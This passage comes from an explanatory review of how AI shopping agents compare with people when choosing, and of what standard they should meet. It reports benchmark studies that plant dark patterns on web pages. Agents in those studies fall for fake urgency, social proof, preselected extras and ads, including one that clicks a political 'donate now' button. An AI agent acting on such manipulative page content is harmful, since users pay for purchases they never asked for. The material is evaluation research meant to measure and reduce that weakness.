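The models' success depended on the quality of the offers. Suppose the game offered the basket with the fewest prizes instead. It would hold about four of each, and a model that still accepted every offer would earn about 120 points. If a share q of the offers were good and the rest were of this bad kind, it would average

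179.54 × q + 120.46 × (1 − q)

points. For GPT-4o, which earned 162.70 points by searching, accepting blindly would pay only if at least 71 percent of the offers were good. For GPT-4o Mini, 38 percent would be enough, because it searched so badly that it would gain from trusting a source that was usually wrong.

These offers are hypothetical, and the models might have declined them if the game had described them differently. But the rounds with suggestions show that cues can lower actual scores. GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points without suggestions. With early suggestions, people earned 172, but no model in the preprint earned more than 159. GPT-4o therefore scored at least 12 points lower in rounds that gave it a free cell and suggested a random basket.

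### Outcome or process

The identical scores in the default rounds illustrate the central argument of the position paper by Cherep and colleagues. The paper compares two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. Someone who sees only the discount can't tell which negotiator made the threats, and the discount predicts poorly how either will behave next time.

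They express the argument formally. Let M be an agent's score and φ a property that someone cares about, such as robustness. If there are two agents A and B for which

M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score does not identify the property. Testers need another measure, taken from what the agents do along the way, that differs whenever φ does. With a default present, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had the same score. The number of cells they opened in other rounds would have distinguished them.

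The problem is older than language models. The position paper describes a 2021 experiment by Seyde and colleagues on controllers for simulated machines. A controller that could only switch fully on or off scored as well on standard tests as controllers that made finer adjustments, but such abrupt switching could damage a real machine.

The best reply accepts the logic but denies that process matters apart from outcomes. A worse method should lead to a worse result somewhere, so testers can score results in more situations. Scores alone show the 20-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini once the default was gone. The damaged machine is also an outcome. Even the proposed test for shopping agents checks what the agent recommends when the ratings change, not how it reaches the recommendation.

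Cherep and colleagues anticipate a version of this reply, which they call broadly utilitarian. They answer that an agent's process is often the most reliable evidence of what outcomes to expect when conditions change. This is a good answer, but it implies that process matters mainly because it predicts outcomes, which a defender of outcome scores could accept. The remaining disagreement is mostly practical. Testers can't try every web page, but if they see a model accept an offer without opening a cell, they can foresee trouble with bad offers before anyone makes one.

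They also doubt that scoring agents on several goals at once would help, because two agents could match on every goal and still use different strategies. They also note that testers can add a goal only after identifying the property behind it. That is true, but a behavioral test has much the same limitation, since someone has to think of the change that would expose the problem.

Cherep and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that scores miss much of how models differ from people. They measured the gap between each model and people in earnings and in process, divided each gap by the usual spread of the results, and found that the gaps in process were often larger. Part of this pattern probably comes from the measure. Some baskets are much better than others, so earnings vary greatly from round to round, and dividing by that large spread makes even a difference of several points look small.

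Judging a choice by the process behind it can also mislead, because a process that looks clearly wrong may barely affect the result. Gemini 1.5 Pro always started in the discounted row, even when another prize was worth more, but this seems to have reduced its earnings little, if at all. In the preprint, it earned 175 points with the discount and 165 without. People earned 179 with the discount, which was not significantly more than Gemini earned.

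### Consistency is a different virtue

Economists also often test rationality by checking whether someone's choices are consistent. A shopper who buys tea when coffee costs the same, and later buys coffee when tea is cheaper, has been inconsistent unless their tastes have changed. The test doesn't require knowing whether tea or coffee is better.

Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong applied such a test to an early GPT model in *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023). The model divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others, and its choices were more consistent than people's. That model is long out of date, but there is similar evidence from later work. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues asked a range of models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models had more coherent preferences.

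It would be a mistake to infer that such models are hard to nudge. A test of consistency changes the options or their prices and keeps the presentation the same, while a test of nudging does the reverse. Let c(S, f) be the option that an agent chooses from the set S under presentation f. The agent is consistent if, for a given f, its choices from different sets all fit a single ranking. It resists nudges if

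c(S, f) = c(S, g)

for any two presentations f and g that carry the same information.

An agent can have one property without the other. An agent that always buys the cheapest kettle on a plain page and the most expensive one on a page with a gold border is consistent on each kind of page, but the border reverses its choices. An agent that picks at random follows no ranking, though no border or badge affects how often it picks each kettle. Chen and colleagues found signs of sensitivity to presentation in their own results, since the model's consistency depended on how they worded the choices.

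Consistency can make a nudge look stronger, because a label shifts a consistent shopper's choices more than an inconsistent one's. GPT-4o chose consistently in the headphone tests, but a more flattering description of the same return rate swayed it.

A consistent agent can also fail to do what its user wants. For example, an agent that always chooses the highest-rated headphones is consistent, but it ignores a user's request for the lightest pair.

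## Whether agents should be held to a stricter standard than people

The choice between these standards came up in the peer review of a study of dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrickyArena, a set of four test websites with traps such as an unrequested warranty added to the shopping cart, and found that agents often fell for them. The study had no human participants. In a review printed with the paper, the conference's program committee wrote that if people fell for the tricks about as often, the problem would still be important but "perhaps less concerning".

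Ersoy and colleagues agreed that a human baseline would help, but said they couldn't borrow one from earlier user studies because those studies used different traps, pages and tasks. A proper baseline would need participants who match the census in age, education, employment and internet use, and an experiment that didn't make them suspicious. They left that for a separate study.

Their reply is about how to measure human error and doesn't address the reviewers' assumption that the agents' mistakes would be more acceptable if people erred as much.

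### The case for parity

The assumption seems to rest on an argument like this:

1. The agent makes a choice that the user would otherwise have made.
2. Cues sway the agent no more than they would have swayed the user.
3. If so, the user ends up no worse off.

It would follow that a user who hands over the shopping loses nothing, even if the agent is easy to fool.

However, agents also make choices that their users would never have made. Someone who would check hotel prices once before a trip may let an agent check them every night, and each visit exposes the agent to the countdown clock again. Suppose the clock causes a rushed booking on 10 percent of visits, for people and agents alike. An agent that visits up to 20 times then has an 88 percent chance of a rushed booking, if the visits are independent, compared with 10 percent for a person who visits once. A defender of parity can fairly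 reply that researchers should compare errors per trip instead of per visit, but experiments usually report errors per choice.

An agent that matches people on average can also do worse than the user it shops for. Suppose careful shoppers fall for a pre-ticked insurance box 10 percent of the time and careless ones 50 percent of the time, and there are equally many of each. An agent that falls for it 30 percent of the time matches the average but triples the risk for careful shoppers. They could avoid this by doing their own shopping, but only if they know how careful they are compared with the agent.

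The claim that users are no worse off if nudges sway an agent only as much as a person leaves out the time the agent saves, which strengthens the case for holding both to the same standard. Someone who saves an hour may reasonably accept a slightly worse lamp. But the claim also leaves out what the user knows. Ersoy and colleagues point out that an agent can sign someone up for a subscription without their knowledge. A person who clicks through a free-trial offer has at least seen it and may remember to cancel. If an agent clicks through it, the user may not find out until their card is charged. An agent could avoid much of this problem by listing everything it agreed to.

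So the argument works best for a single purchase by a fairly typical shopper who can see what the agent did. Even then, it shows only that delegating does no harm. If the developer could easily prevent the agent's mistakes, the user may still have a reasonable complaint.

### The case for strictness

The argument for a stricter standard is that agents, unlike people, don't get tired or bored, one model's mistake repeats across all its users, anyone can easily test how cues affect a model, and people delegate to agents in order to choose better.

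A mistake such as booking the wrong flight does the same harm whether or not the person was tired. Tiredness matters to the standard we set because there is little point in demanding what people can't do, such as comparing forty kettles with full attention. If agents have no such limits, we can demand more of them.

But agents do have limits, starting with the cost of computation. This cost is a weak excuse for a hasty choice, because even the expensive reasoning in the prize game came to only around a cent per decision. If a bad kettle costs its buyer $10, the extra cent pays for itself once it lowers the chance of a bad choice by 0.1 percentage points. For someone who values their time at $10 an hour, a cent is worth less than four seconds of thinking.

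The excuse is better when less is at stake. An agent that makes thousands of tiny decisions a day, such as which of two similar web pages to open first, may have less than a cent to gain from each. The excuse is also good when more reasoning wouldn't help, as with some of the discounts in the prize game.

Agents have something like limited attention too. Ersoy and colleagues explain that many web agents work from a condensed version of the page. Some use the accessibility tree, a short description that browsers generate for assistive technology. An agent may never receive a detail that a person would see. But a developer chose that format and could choose a fuller one, whereas human fatigue is nobody's choice. The company that set these limits therefore can't use them as an excuse, though they may excuse the model.

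When many people use the same agent, the expected number of mistakes need not rise, but the actual number can vary much more. Suppose 100,000 people come across a pre-ticked insurance box, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of missing it. About 20,000 of them will buy the insurance, give or take a few hundred. Now suppose they all use the same agent, with a 20 percent chance that it misses the box for every user and an 80 percent chance that it misses it for none. The expected number of buyers is still 20,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

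Repetition therefore makes the worst case much worse without raising the average loss. This matters when losses do more damage if they happen together, as when many companies' purchasing agents all pick the same failing supplier. But a developer can correct a repeated mistake once for everyone, which isn't possible with 100,000 distracted shoppers.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) rejects a similar argument about scale. It points out that some people's decisions also affect millions, such as supreme court rulings, and argues that a decision with wide effects calls for a high standard whether a person or a machine makes it. That seems right, but a popular shopping agent affects many people and an ordinary shopper doesn't. The agent would therefore still face a stricter standard than the shopper, though because of its reach rather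 than because it is a machine.

Models are cheap to test, which is a more serious problem for parity because it affects whether agents really are as hard to sway as people. The test shop study included far more trials on models than on people, and a seller could likewise try a hundred labels on a model before publishing a page. Suppose these labels shift the choices of both people and the model by 10 percentage points on average, but one of them shifts the model's choices by 60. An experiment that averages over the labels will find parity. But the seller will use the label with the 60-point effect, so the agent's users won't get the average result.

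Large websites also test their pages on people, but they need many visitors to do it, and visitors who feel cheated may complain or leave. Even a small seller can afford to test a model, and a model that starts each trial afresh can't learn from earlier ones. A fair test of parity between people and agents would therefore have to include a search for the cues that work best on each.

Developers can also use inexpensive testing to improve agents. Cherep and colleagues propose that developers repeatedly find an unwanted behavior, turn it into a training signal or a constraint, and retest the changed model on new cases. Developers could run an agent through 10,000 trial purchases every time a supplier redesigned its website, which no employer could do with a purchasing manager. A demanding standard is therefore easier to check for agents than for people, and probably easier for agents to meet.

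Only some users delegate in order to choose better. Many people who ask an agent for a desk lamp just want to avoid the effort of choosing one. Zerilli and colleagues mostly oppose double standards, but they would probably accept one where machines become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, because they see no other reason to use an algorithm apart from efficiency. In shopping, though, saving time may be the whole point. A company that sells an agent as an expert bargain hunter invites a higher standard than one whose agent reorders printer paper.

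These arguments support holding agents to a stricter standard than human behavior, but not to perfect rationality. An agent with a few cents to spend on a search can't find the best of 4,000 lamps. Cherep and colleagues conclude from the history of economics that researchers should study all behavioral systems, which would include agents, as boundedly rational. An agent's limits would then excuse some of its errors, though someone still has to decide which limits are acceptable.

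### A competent person acting for someone else

The law already has ways of dealing with this problem when people choose on someone else's behalf. Brokers, for example, have a duty of best execution. FINRA, the organisation that oversees American brokerage firms, sets out this duty in *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*. The rule requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security, so that the customer gets as good a price as market conditions allow. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* restates the duty, though Quadrant Regulatory (2026), a consultancy, reports that FINRA is reviewing its guidance on it.

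Under the rule, a broker who checked sensibly but missed a better price may still have met the duty. To judge diligence, FINRA considers the type of market, the size of the transaction, how many markets the broker checked, how accessible the price quotations were and what the customer's order specified. A broker can't defend a careless trade by showing that the customer would have done no better alone, though the parity argument would allow that defense.

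Under the rule, a firm also can't justify using a worse market by saying it had too few staff to handle orders. By analogy, a company that sells a shopping agent couldn't excuse bad purchases by saying it had set the agent to minimal reasoning to save money. A firm also can't send an order to a worse market in return for business or services. For a shopping agent, the equivalent would be favoring a shop that pays the agent's provider.

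If a customer, unprompted, tells the broker to send an order to a particular market, the broker can do so without looking for a better market. A user who insists on one shop, or on the cheapest reasoning setting, would be in a similar position, but a user who never changed the provider's preset wouldn't be, since they gave no instruction.

A broker doesn't have to examine every order separately either. The firm may route orders automatically if it reviews the results at least quarterly, compares them with what competing markets offer, and then either changes its arrangements or justifies keeping them. A similar rule would be a more sensible way to judge the models that did well in the prize game by accepting every default. Automatic acceptance could be fine as long as someone regularly checked that the offers were still good.

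The comparison is imperfect because a share is the same wherever the broker buys it. The broker has to find a good price for something the customer has already chosen, much like an agent told to buy one particular pair of headphones. But if the user asks for "a decent desk lamp", the agent must also decide what to buy, and the best-execution rule offers little guidance on that. We can still check whether the agent looked at several lamps, followed the user's instructions and avoided conflicts of interest, even when nobody can say which lamp was best.

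Irrelevant influences affect professionals too. Zerilli and colleagues cite a research review which found that prejudicial publicity about court cases affects judges and jurors similarly. A standard based on what professionals actually do would still be a human baseline, just from a different group of people. The broker's rule avoids this problem because it describes what a competent broker should do, whatever the average broker does.

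It also makes clear who is responsible. Fining a model would serve no purpose, but FINRA places the duty on the firm, which can't transfer it to anyone else. A similar rule would stop a company that sells a shopping agent from blaming the laboratory that trained the model.

For agents that spend other people's money, the standard for human professionals seems better than parity with people or perfection. It allows for the effort of searching without letting the provider decide how little searching is enough. An agent that reorders printer paper would need less diligence than one that buys a company's machinery, since the diligence required depends on the size and type of the transaction.

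### Whether strictness is a double standard

Treating agents and people differently is a double standard when there is no relevant difference between them. Zerilli and colleagues say some proposals for transparent algorithms do this. Regulators want algorithms to reveal their inner workings, though people can't reveal their own. A loan officer can give reasons for rejecting an application, but the real cause may have been the applicant's scruffy clothes. They argue that how much transparency we require should depend on what is at stake, not on who or what makes the decision.

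Judging an agent as we would a human professional passes this test. The agent faces a stricter standard than a user who shops alone, but so would a human assistant spending the user's money. It might be a double standard if a company excused its purchasing manager for falling for a fake discount but scrapped an agent for the same mistake.

Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that algorithms differ from people in a relevant way even if they are as transparent as people. The hidden processes behind human decisions are stable and similar from person to person, while those behind AI decisions change quickly and differ between systems. Hill argues that if new kinds of people varied as much and might be as indifferent to human concerns, we shouldn't trust them with our decisions either.

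This is consistent with the argument that one model's mistake repeats across users, because copies of one model behave much alike, but a different model or an updated version may behave differently. In the test shop, for example, GPT-4.1 Nano tended to buy the first product it viewed, which most other models didn't do and nobody could have predicted from watching people shop.

Hill's argument is less convincing for nudges than for the larger dangers he has in mind, such as an AI system that destroys humanity while carrying out its instructions, because people's responses to nudges also vary a good deal. His argument also supports testing agents more rather than allowing them fewer errors. Once a model has a long record, there is less reason for extra suspicion, at least until its next update.

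People may want a stricter standard for agents partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues consider it paradoxical that people want explanations from algorithms but not from judges, recruiters or doctors. They attribute this to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide.

People also seem to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this. In the first, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been from information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the correct answers, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both, and some skipped this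 stage. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own next ten predictions or the model's.

Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. But those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if it had done better than they had. Seeing their own mistakes didn't make them significantly less likely to bet on themselves. In two of the other experiments, people predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, yet seeing its predictions still made them less likely to choose it.

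Losing confidence quickly can be reasonable, because a fixed formula will repeat its mistake in the same case, while a person may learn. In these experiments, though, losing confidence cost the participants money. Anger at an agent that bought the wrong kettle is therefore weak evidence that people would have chosen better. Someone who stops using the agent may go back to making more mistakes.

The model in these experiments was a simple formula that made forecasts, and people may react differently to an agent that spends their money. If they react the same way, companies have a commercial reason to build agents that do better than people, since customers won't forgive an agent for errors they forgive in themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. A shopping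 agent that lets its user change the final choice might therefore keep more customers, even if it chooses no better.

### Which people to compare agents with

Whether an agent matches people also depends on the people it is compared with. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A critic makes this mistake by faulting an agent for keeping a bad default and assuming, without evidence, that people would have noticed it. The paper also notes that critics examine AI systems' performance closely but pay much less attention to how researchers select and score the people used for comparison.

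Researchers can also make an agent look good by comparing it with weak human performance. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) cites a study that compared ChatGPT 3.5 with doctors who had answered 195 questions on Reddit. Raters judged 78 percent of the model's answers good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the doctors'. But doctors may put less care into a reply to a stranger online than into advice for their own patients.

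The human baselines from the prize game and the grocery shop have a similar problem, because the participants had little at stake. It's hard to say which way this biases the comparison, since boredom could make people look easier to sway with defaults but harder to sway with labels.

Suppose a false "expert pick" label leads 20 percent of online volunteers, 12 percent of shoppers spending their own money, and 5 percent of professional buyers to buy a worse product. An agent that makes this mistake 10 percent of the time would do better than the volunteers and shoppers but worse than the professionals, so whether it passes depends on what the test is for.

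Under the parity argument, an agent should be compared with the person whose choice it replaces. For a consumer shopping agent, that is its users, spending their own money. The census-matched sample that Ersoy and colleagues describe would suit this comparison only if users resemble the whole population, and early users may well be younger or more used to the internet. A company that replaces its purchasing department with an agent should compare the agent with the buyers it employed. Experts are a useful comparison for an agent sold as an expert, although they make mistakes too.

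People and agents should also be tested under comparable conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from cognitive science between what a system does on a test and what it is capable of. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, similarly argue that factors unrelated to an ability can hide it, so a model's failure is only provisional evidence that the ability is missing. For instance, an agent might leave an unwanted warranty in the cart because its software can't click the small "remove" button, and a person with a broken mouse would have the same problem.

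The user pays for the warranty either way, so this distinction doesn't excuse the agent as a product, but the developer can use it to see whether to fix the clicking or the decision. Millière and Rathkopf add that models can also succeed for the wrong reasons. An agent might resist a misleading badge only because the condensed page left the badge out, and that success would end once the developer switched to a fuller format.

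Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, argue that accurate claims about algorithms depend on rigorous comparisons with people on the same task. Such comparisons require testing enough people. Suppose 100 people see a label, another 100 don't, and each chooses once between two similar products. If the label appears to shift their choices by 10 percentage points, the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −4 to 24 points. An agent with a shift of 20 points wouldn't differ significantly from these people, but it would be wrong to conclude that the agent and people are equally susceptible. Measuring the human shift to within 3 points would take about 2,100 people in each group.

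## Manipulative web pages, tested on agents and on people

It is easier to compare agents with people when a page works against the user, because then there is a wrong answer. An agent that followed the satisfaction label in the grocery shop may have chosen well. But someone who asked for a jacket didn't ask for a protection plan, so an agent that buys the plan has made a mistake. Researchers can therefore score susceptibility as an error rate:

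error rate = runs that fell for the trick / (runs that fell for it + runs that avoided it)

Researchers have to decide what counts as falling for a trick and what to do with runs that went wrong for other reasons. Two recent studies reach different conclusions about whether agents do worse than people, partly because their researchers made these decisions differently.

### A draw on live shopping sites

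In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) added dark patterns to 55 live consumer websites, including Amazon and Ikea. A browser extension changed only the relevant page as it loaded. A language model drafted the code for each pattern, and a researcher revised it until the pattern looked and worked like part of the site. *SusBench* has 123 patterns of nine types and 313 tasks in which shoppers encounter them, such as adding a particular jacket to the bag.

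The researchers told 29 people that they were in a simulated shopping experiment and gave them 10 to 20 tasks each. Afterwards, 25 of the 29 thought the tricks came from the websites themselves. Five agents also did the tasks. Three used Browser Use, open-source software that lets a model operate a browser, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents, which see only screenshots.

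People avoided the tricks 67.5 percent of the time, Browser Use with GPT-5 68.3 percent, and the other agents 62.4 to 66.0 percent. The table shows the rates for each type of trick.

| Type | Example | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | A fee that appears only after a click | 18% | 8–15% |
| Preselection | A preselected extra for $99.99 a year | 44% | 13–37% |
| Trick wording | A button with a double negative | 47% | 34–52% |
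| Disguised ad | An ad that looks like one of the site's own buttons | 60% | 45–84% |
| Pop-up ad | A pop-up with a hard-to-see close button | 86% | 66–100% |
| Confirm shaming | A "no" button that makes the shopper sound uncaring | 85% | 83–97% |
| Fake social proof | A claim that 99% of customers add the protection plan | 91% | 93–94% |
| Forced action | A message implying that the shopper must download an app | 92% | 83–92% |
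| False hierarchy | A paid option with the more prominent button | 100% | 95–100% |

Some of the low scores look worse than they are. Shoppers who clicked at random would avoid a two-button trick question half the time, which is about how often people and agents avoided it. Guo and colleagues also recorded a failure whenever a shopper never opened the hidden text, even if reading it wouldn't have changed the purchase. This strict rule applied to both people and agents.

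How an agent views a page also seems to affect which ads it avoids. The two agents that used only screenshots avoided 84 percent of disguised ads but only 66 percent of pop-up ads. Browser Use also reads the page's code, which lists a close button even when it is hard to see. Its three versions avoided at least 93 percent of pop-up ads but only 45 to 69 percent of disguised ads. Browser Use draws a box around each button before showing the page to the model, and Guo and colleagues found cases where the word "Advertisement" fell outside the box.

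The overall difference between people and agents wasn't statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the experiment would clearly have detected a gap of 40 points but could easily have missed one of six or seven. All five agents did worse than people on preselected extras. Together, they avoided these about 25 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for people. By a rough calculation, that gap is barely significant even before correcting for the nine types of manipulation tested.

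### Pages on which agents did much worse

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) reported a gap of about 40 points for most of their agents. They tested the agents on 600 tasks on websites generated by language models and 100 on archived copies of real pages. For the generated sites, they gave a model examples of known dark patterns and had it build similar ones. They then checked these by hand and threw out almost 70 percent, because the trick didn't work properly, nobody could complete the task, or the task was too similar to another.

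The 200 people the researchers recruited online fell for the tricks 31.0 percent of the time on the generated sites and 33.4 percent on the real pages. The six main agents averaged about 71 percent on the generated sites and 66 percent on the real pages. The paper's summary gives the agents' rate as over 70 percent on both, which is a little too high for the real pages. OpenAI's o3, running in Browser Use, had the lowest rates, at 59.6 and 55.0 percent.

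Agents completed nearly all the generated tasks once the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the tasks themselves weren't too hard. With the patterns in place, GPT-5 completed 26 percent, compared with 81 percent for people.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The two studies found almost the same results for people and used several of the same models. The table shows how often the tricks worked on people and on those models.

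| | Guo and colleagues | Cuvin and colleagues, generated sites | Cuvin and colleagues, real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 31.0% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 | 31.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% | 75.6% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.0% and 37.6% | 68.3% | 67.5% |

So neither the choice of models nor the treatment of failed runs can explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues left out runs in which the agent never responded to the trick, which were 6 to 13 percent of each agent's total. Even if all of those runs had counted as errors, no agent's error rate would have passed 45 percent. Cuvin and colleagues kept failed runs, so an agent that got stuck before reaching the trick counted as not falling for it. This makes agents look less susceptible, and dropping those runs would widen the disagreement.

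The software around the model may explain a little of the difference. Cuvin and colleagues ran most models in a basic program adapted from an earlier web agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computer-use agents, tested on 60 tasks each, fell for only 41.7 and 46.6 percent of the tricks, much closer to the *SusBench* results. But these agents failed outright in 38 and 28 percent of runs, and if those runs are excluded, they may have fallen for around two thirds of the tricks.

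The results probably differ mostly because the tricks differ. On the generated sites, GPT-5 fell for 89 percent of social-proof tricks, compared with 18 percent for people. For false urgency, such as countdown clocks, the figures were 77 and 23 percent, and for obstruction, such as making a subscription hard to cancel, 96 and 44 percent. These three categories make up 45 percent of the generated tasks but account for about two thirds of the gap between GPT-5 and people. SusBench has no category for urgency or obstruction, and its fake social proof only promotes things the user didn't ask for.

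The results are most similar where the two sets of tricks are most alike. Cuvin and colleagues use "sneaking" to mean preselected extras, hidden fees and items that a site slips into the cart. People fell for these tricks 55 percent of the time, GPT-5 63 percent and o3 50 percent. The hand-checked designs also seem to have been harder in general. People fell for 34 percent of forced-action tricks on the generated sites but 8 percent of those that Guo and colleagues built.

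Cuvin and colleagues do not seem to have picked tricks because they fooled agents. Their method lets a model make a task harder after seeing how an agent did on it, but they stopped after one round, so they never refined a trick this way. For the real pages, a model flagged likely dark patterns and people confirmed them. That should have favored tricks that models can recognize, which would help agents if anything.

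A more serious problem is that the error rate for urgency and social proof includes some choices that may not have hurt the user. In one task, the user wanted the best air fryer, and two cost $882.90 each. One was advertised as reduced from $1,669.99, and the agent chose it for that reason. The reasoning is poor, but a user who gets an equally good air fryer at the same price has lost nothing. When Cuvin and colleagues later tested warnings against these two tactics, they told agents to pick any other item. An agent that followed this advice could pass up the better product.

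Together, the studies show that an agent can match people on one set of pages and do far worse on another. They don't show how agents compare with people on the web as a whole, because neither collection is a random sample of it. Of the 100 real pages, for instance, 45 involved sneaking and only 4 urgency. A better test would try both sets of tricks on the same people and agents, run the agents in the same software, and score the results by the same rules.

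### Fake popularity and real endorsements

The shoppers in *SusBench* were not swayed by the claim that 99 percent of customers buy the protection plan. But in the test shop, labels such as "best seller" or an expert's recommendation strongly influenced several models, and GPT-4o would pay much more for headphones with such a claim.

One likely reason is that the protection plan was an extra. The user had asked for a particular product, so the agent could refuse the plan just by sticking to the request. The plan also added to the bill, which is another reason to refuse it. An agent looking for "the best product" has to choose something, so it may use a label to break a tie. The high error rates for social proof in DECEPTICON fit this explanation, because agents there had to choose among products and the promotion was relevant to that choice.

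The format may also matter, because a pop-up with a "no thanks" button looks like a sales pitch, while a line under the product's title looks like a description. A claim about 99 percent of customers is also hard to believe.

The experiments also measured different things. Guo and colleagues recorded whether shoppers bought the plan, but didn't offer the same plan without the claim about other customers. If agents would have refused the plan 99 percent of the time without the claim, a refusal rate of 93 percent would mean the claim had worked on some of them. The test shop did include such a comparison.

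One result doesn't fit neatly with the others. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 types of dark pattern, and all six avoided the tricks based on social proof, scarcity and urgency. The agents' explanations suggest this was partly luck, because they often took the first or cheapest option and the trick favored a different one. GPT-4o, for example, got past an emotional appeal by "selecting the first item with a reasonable price" and never mentioned the appeal. The paper also tested each type on only one website, so a different layout might have changed the results.

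An experimenter could separate these explanations by adding the same sentence about other customers to a protection plan in some runs and to one of two jackets in others. Comparison runs would offer the same choices without the sentence.

### Whether better agents fall for more tricks

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. They tested four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Of the tricks, 43.8 percent worked on the smallest model and 73.7 percent worked on the largest.

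This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, compared with 38.6 percent for the largest. In at least 44 percent of its runs, the smallest model neither finished the task nor fell for the trick, presumably because it got lost. For every task completed, the smallest model fell for about 3.7 tricks and the largest for about 1.9. So a user who wants the shopping done would still prefer the largest model, although it would fall for more tricks in total.

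More worryingly, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for more of the tricks when it was allowed to reason for longer. It fell for about 38 percent of them with a limit of 256 reasoning tokens and 58 percent with a limit of 2,048. It also completed far more tasks with the higher limit, so it may simply have reached more of the tricks. But that can't explain the further rise with 16,384 tokens, when it fell for 71 percent of the tricks even though the share of tasks it completed dropped from 38.5 to 26.9 percent.

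Cuvin and colleagues describe another air fryer task in which a pop-up announced that one of the air fryers would soon be gone forever. With the small allowance, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing", closed it, and bought a different air fryer. With the largest allowance, Gemini also closed the pop-up, but later remembered it, decided that it "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought the advertised air fryer.

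OpenAI's o3 showed no clear change, with an error rate of 67 percent at low reasoning effort and 70 percent at high effort. The three-point difference means little, since the rate at low effort was 60 percent in the main experiment. In the prize game, however, GPT-5 accepted fewer defaults when it reasoned for longer. It makes sense that extra reasoning would help when the facts on the page are true and do harm when the page contains a false claim that the model takes as evidence.

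Ersoy and colleagues also found that better agents fell for more tricks in TrickyArena. They ran six agents on GPT-4o, with one dark pattern per page, and the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time on average. The table shows how the runs ended, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Agent | Fell for the trick | Completed the task and avoided the trick | Failed the task and avoided the trick | Share of completed tasks in which it fell for the trick |
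|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| Browser Use | 69% | 14% | 17% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% | 38% | 64% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% | 56% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% | 67% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% | 66% | 28% |

The agents with the lowest error rates mostly failed at their tasks. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which such agents failed at the task but avoided the trick. In most, the agent had got stuck or given up before the trick could work.

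That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the three weaker agents fell for fewer tricks even in the tasks they completed, and Agent-E did the job properly more often than any of the others. The weaker agents may have completed mainly the easier tasks, in which the trick was less of an obstacle. Or, as Ersoy and colleagues suspect, the stronger agents may too readily click whatever stands between them and the goal.

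All six agents used the same model, yet their error rates ranged from 12 to 72 percent. This is hard to reconcile with Cuvin and colleagues' view that susceptibility depends mostly on the model and little on the software around it. The effect of changing the model also depended on the software. Averaged over three of the agents, the error rate was 51 percent with GPT-4o, 54 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

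### Several tricks on one page

Real websites often combine dark patterns, so Ersoy and colleagues also tested pages with two, three or four at once. They cite a 2024 review in which consumer regulators found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76 percent of the sites and apps examined, and more than one on 67 percent.

Agents completed fewer tasks as the number of patterns rose, and were more likely to fall for at least one. The second effect is partly due to agents having more chances to fall for one. An agent that falls for each of two patterns 41 percent of the time, independently, will fall for at least one of them 65 percent of the time.

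Some tricks that never worked alone did work when combined with others. Skyvern dismissed a pop-up with shaming language when it was the only obstacle, but when two more followed, it fell for all three. Browser Use ignored a political advertisement on a news page until three other tricks appeared with it, and then clicked the "donate now" button. It was working from the page's code without screenshots, and had opened several overlays at once while still clicking on things behind them, which a person couldn't do.

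These cases may be partly due to chance, since each agent ran each scenario only three times. A trick that works 20 percent of the time will fail three times in a row about half the time. But in the recordings, Browser Use had apparently lost track of what was open on the page, which suggests a real weakness.

### Noticing a trick and acting on it

People and agents tend to fall for the same tricks, but for different reasons. Tang and colleagues gave their 16 tasks to 22 people and the six agents. Both groups did badly on preselected options, trick questions and hidden information, much as people and agents had in SusBench, but did well against shaming and urgency.

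People mostly skimmed or acted out of habit. Several looked only for what stood out, so they missed a line about data collection. Others created an account they didn't need because websites often require one. But when a site slipped a second item into the cart, 70 percent noticed and corrected it.

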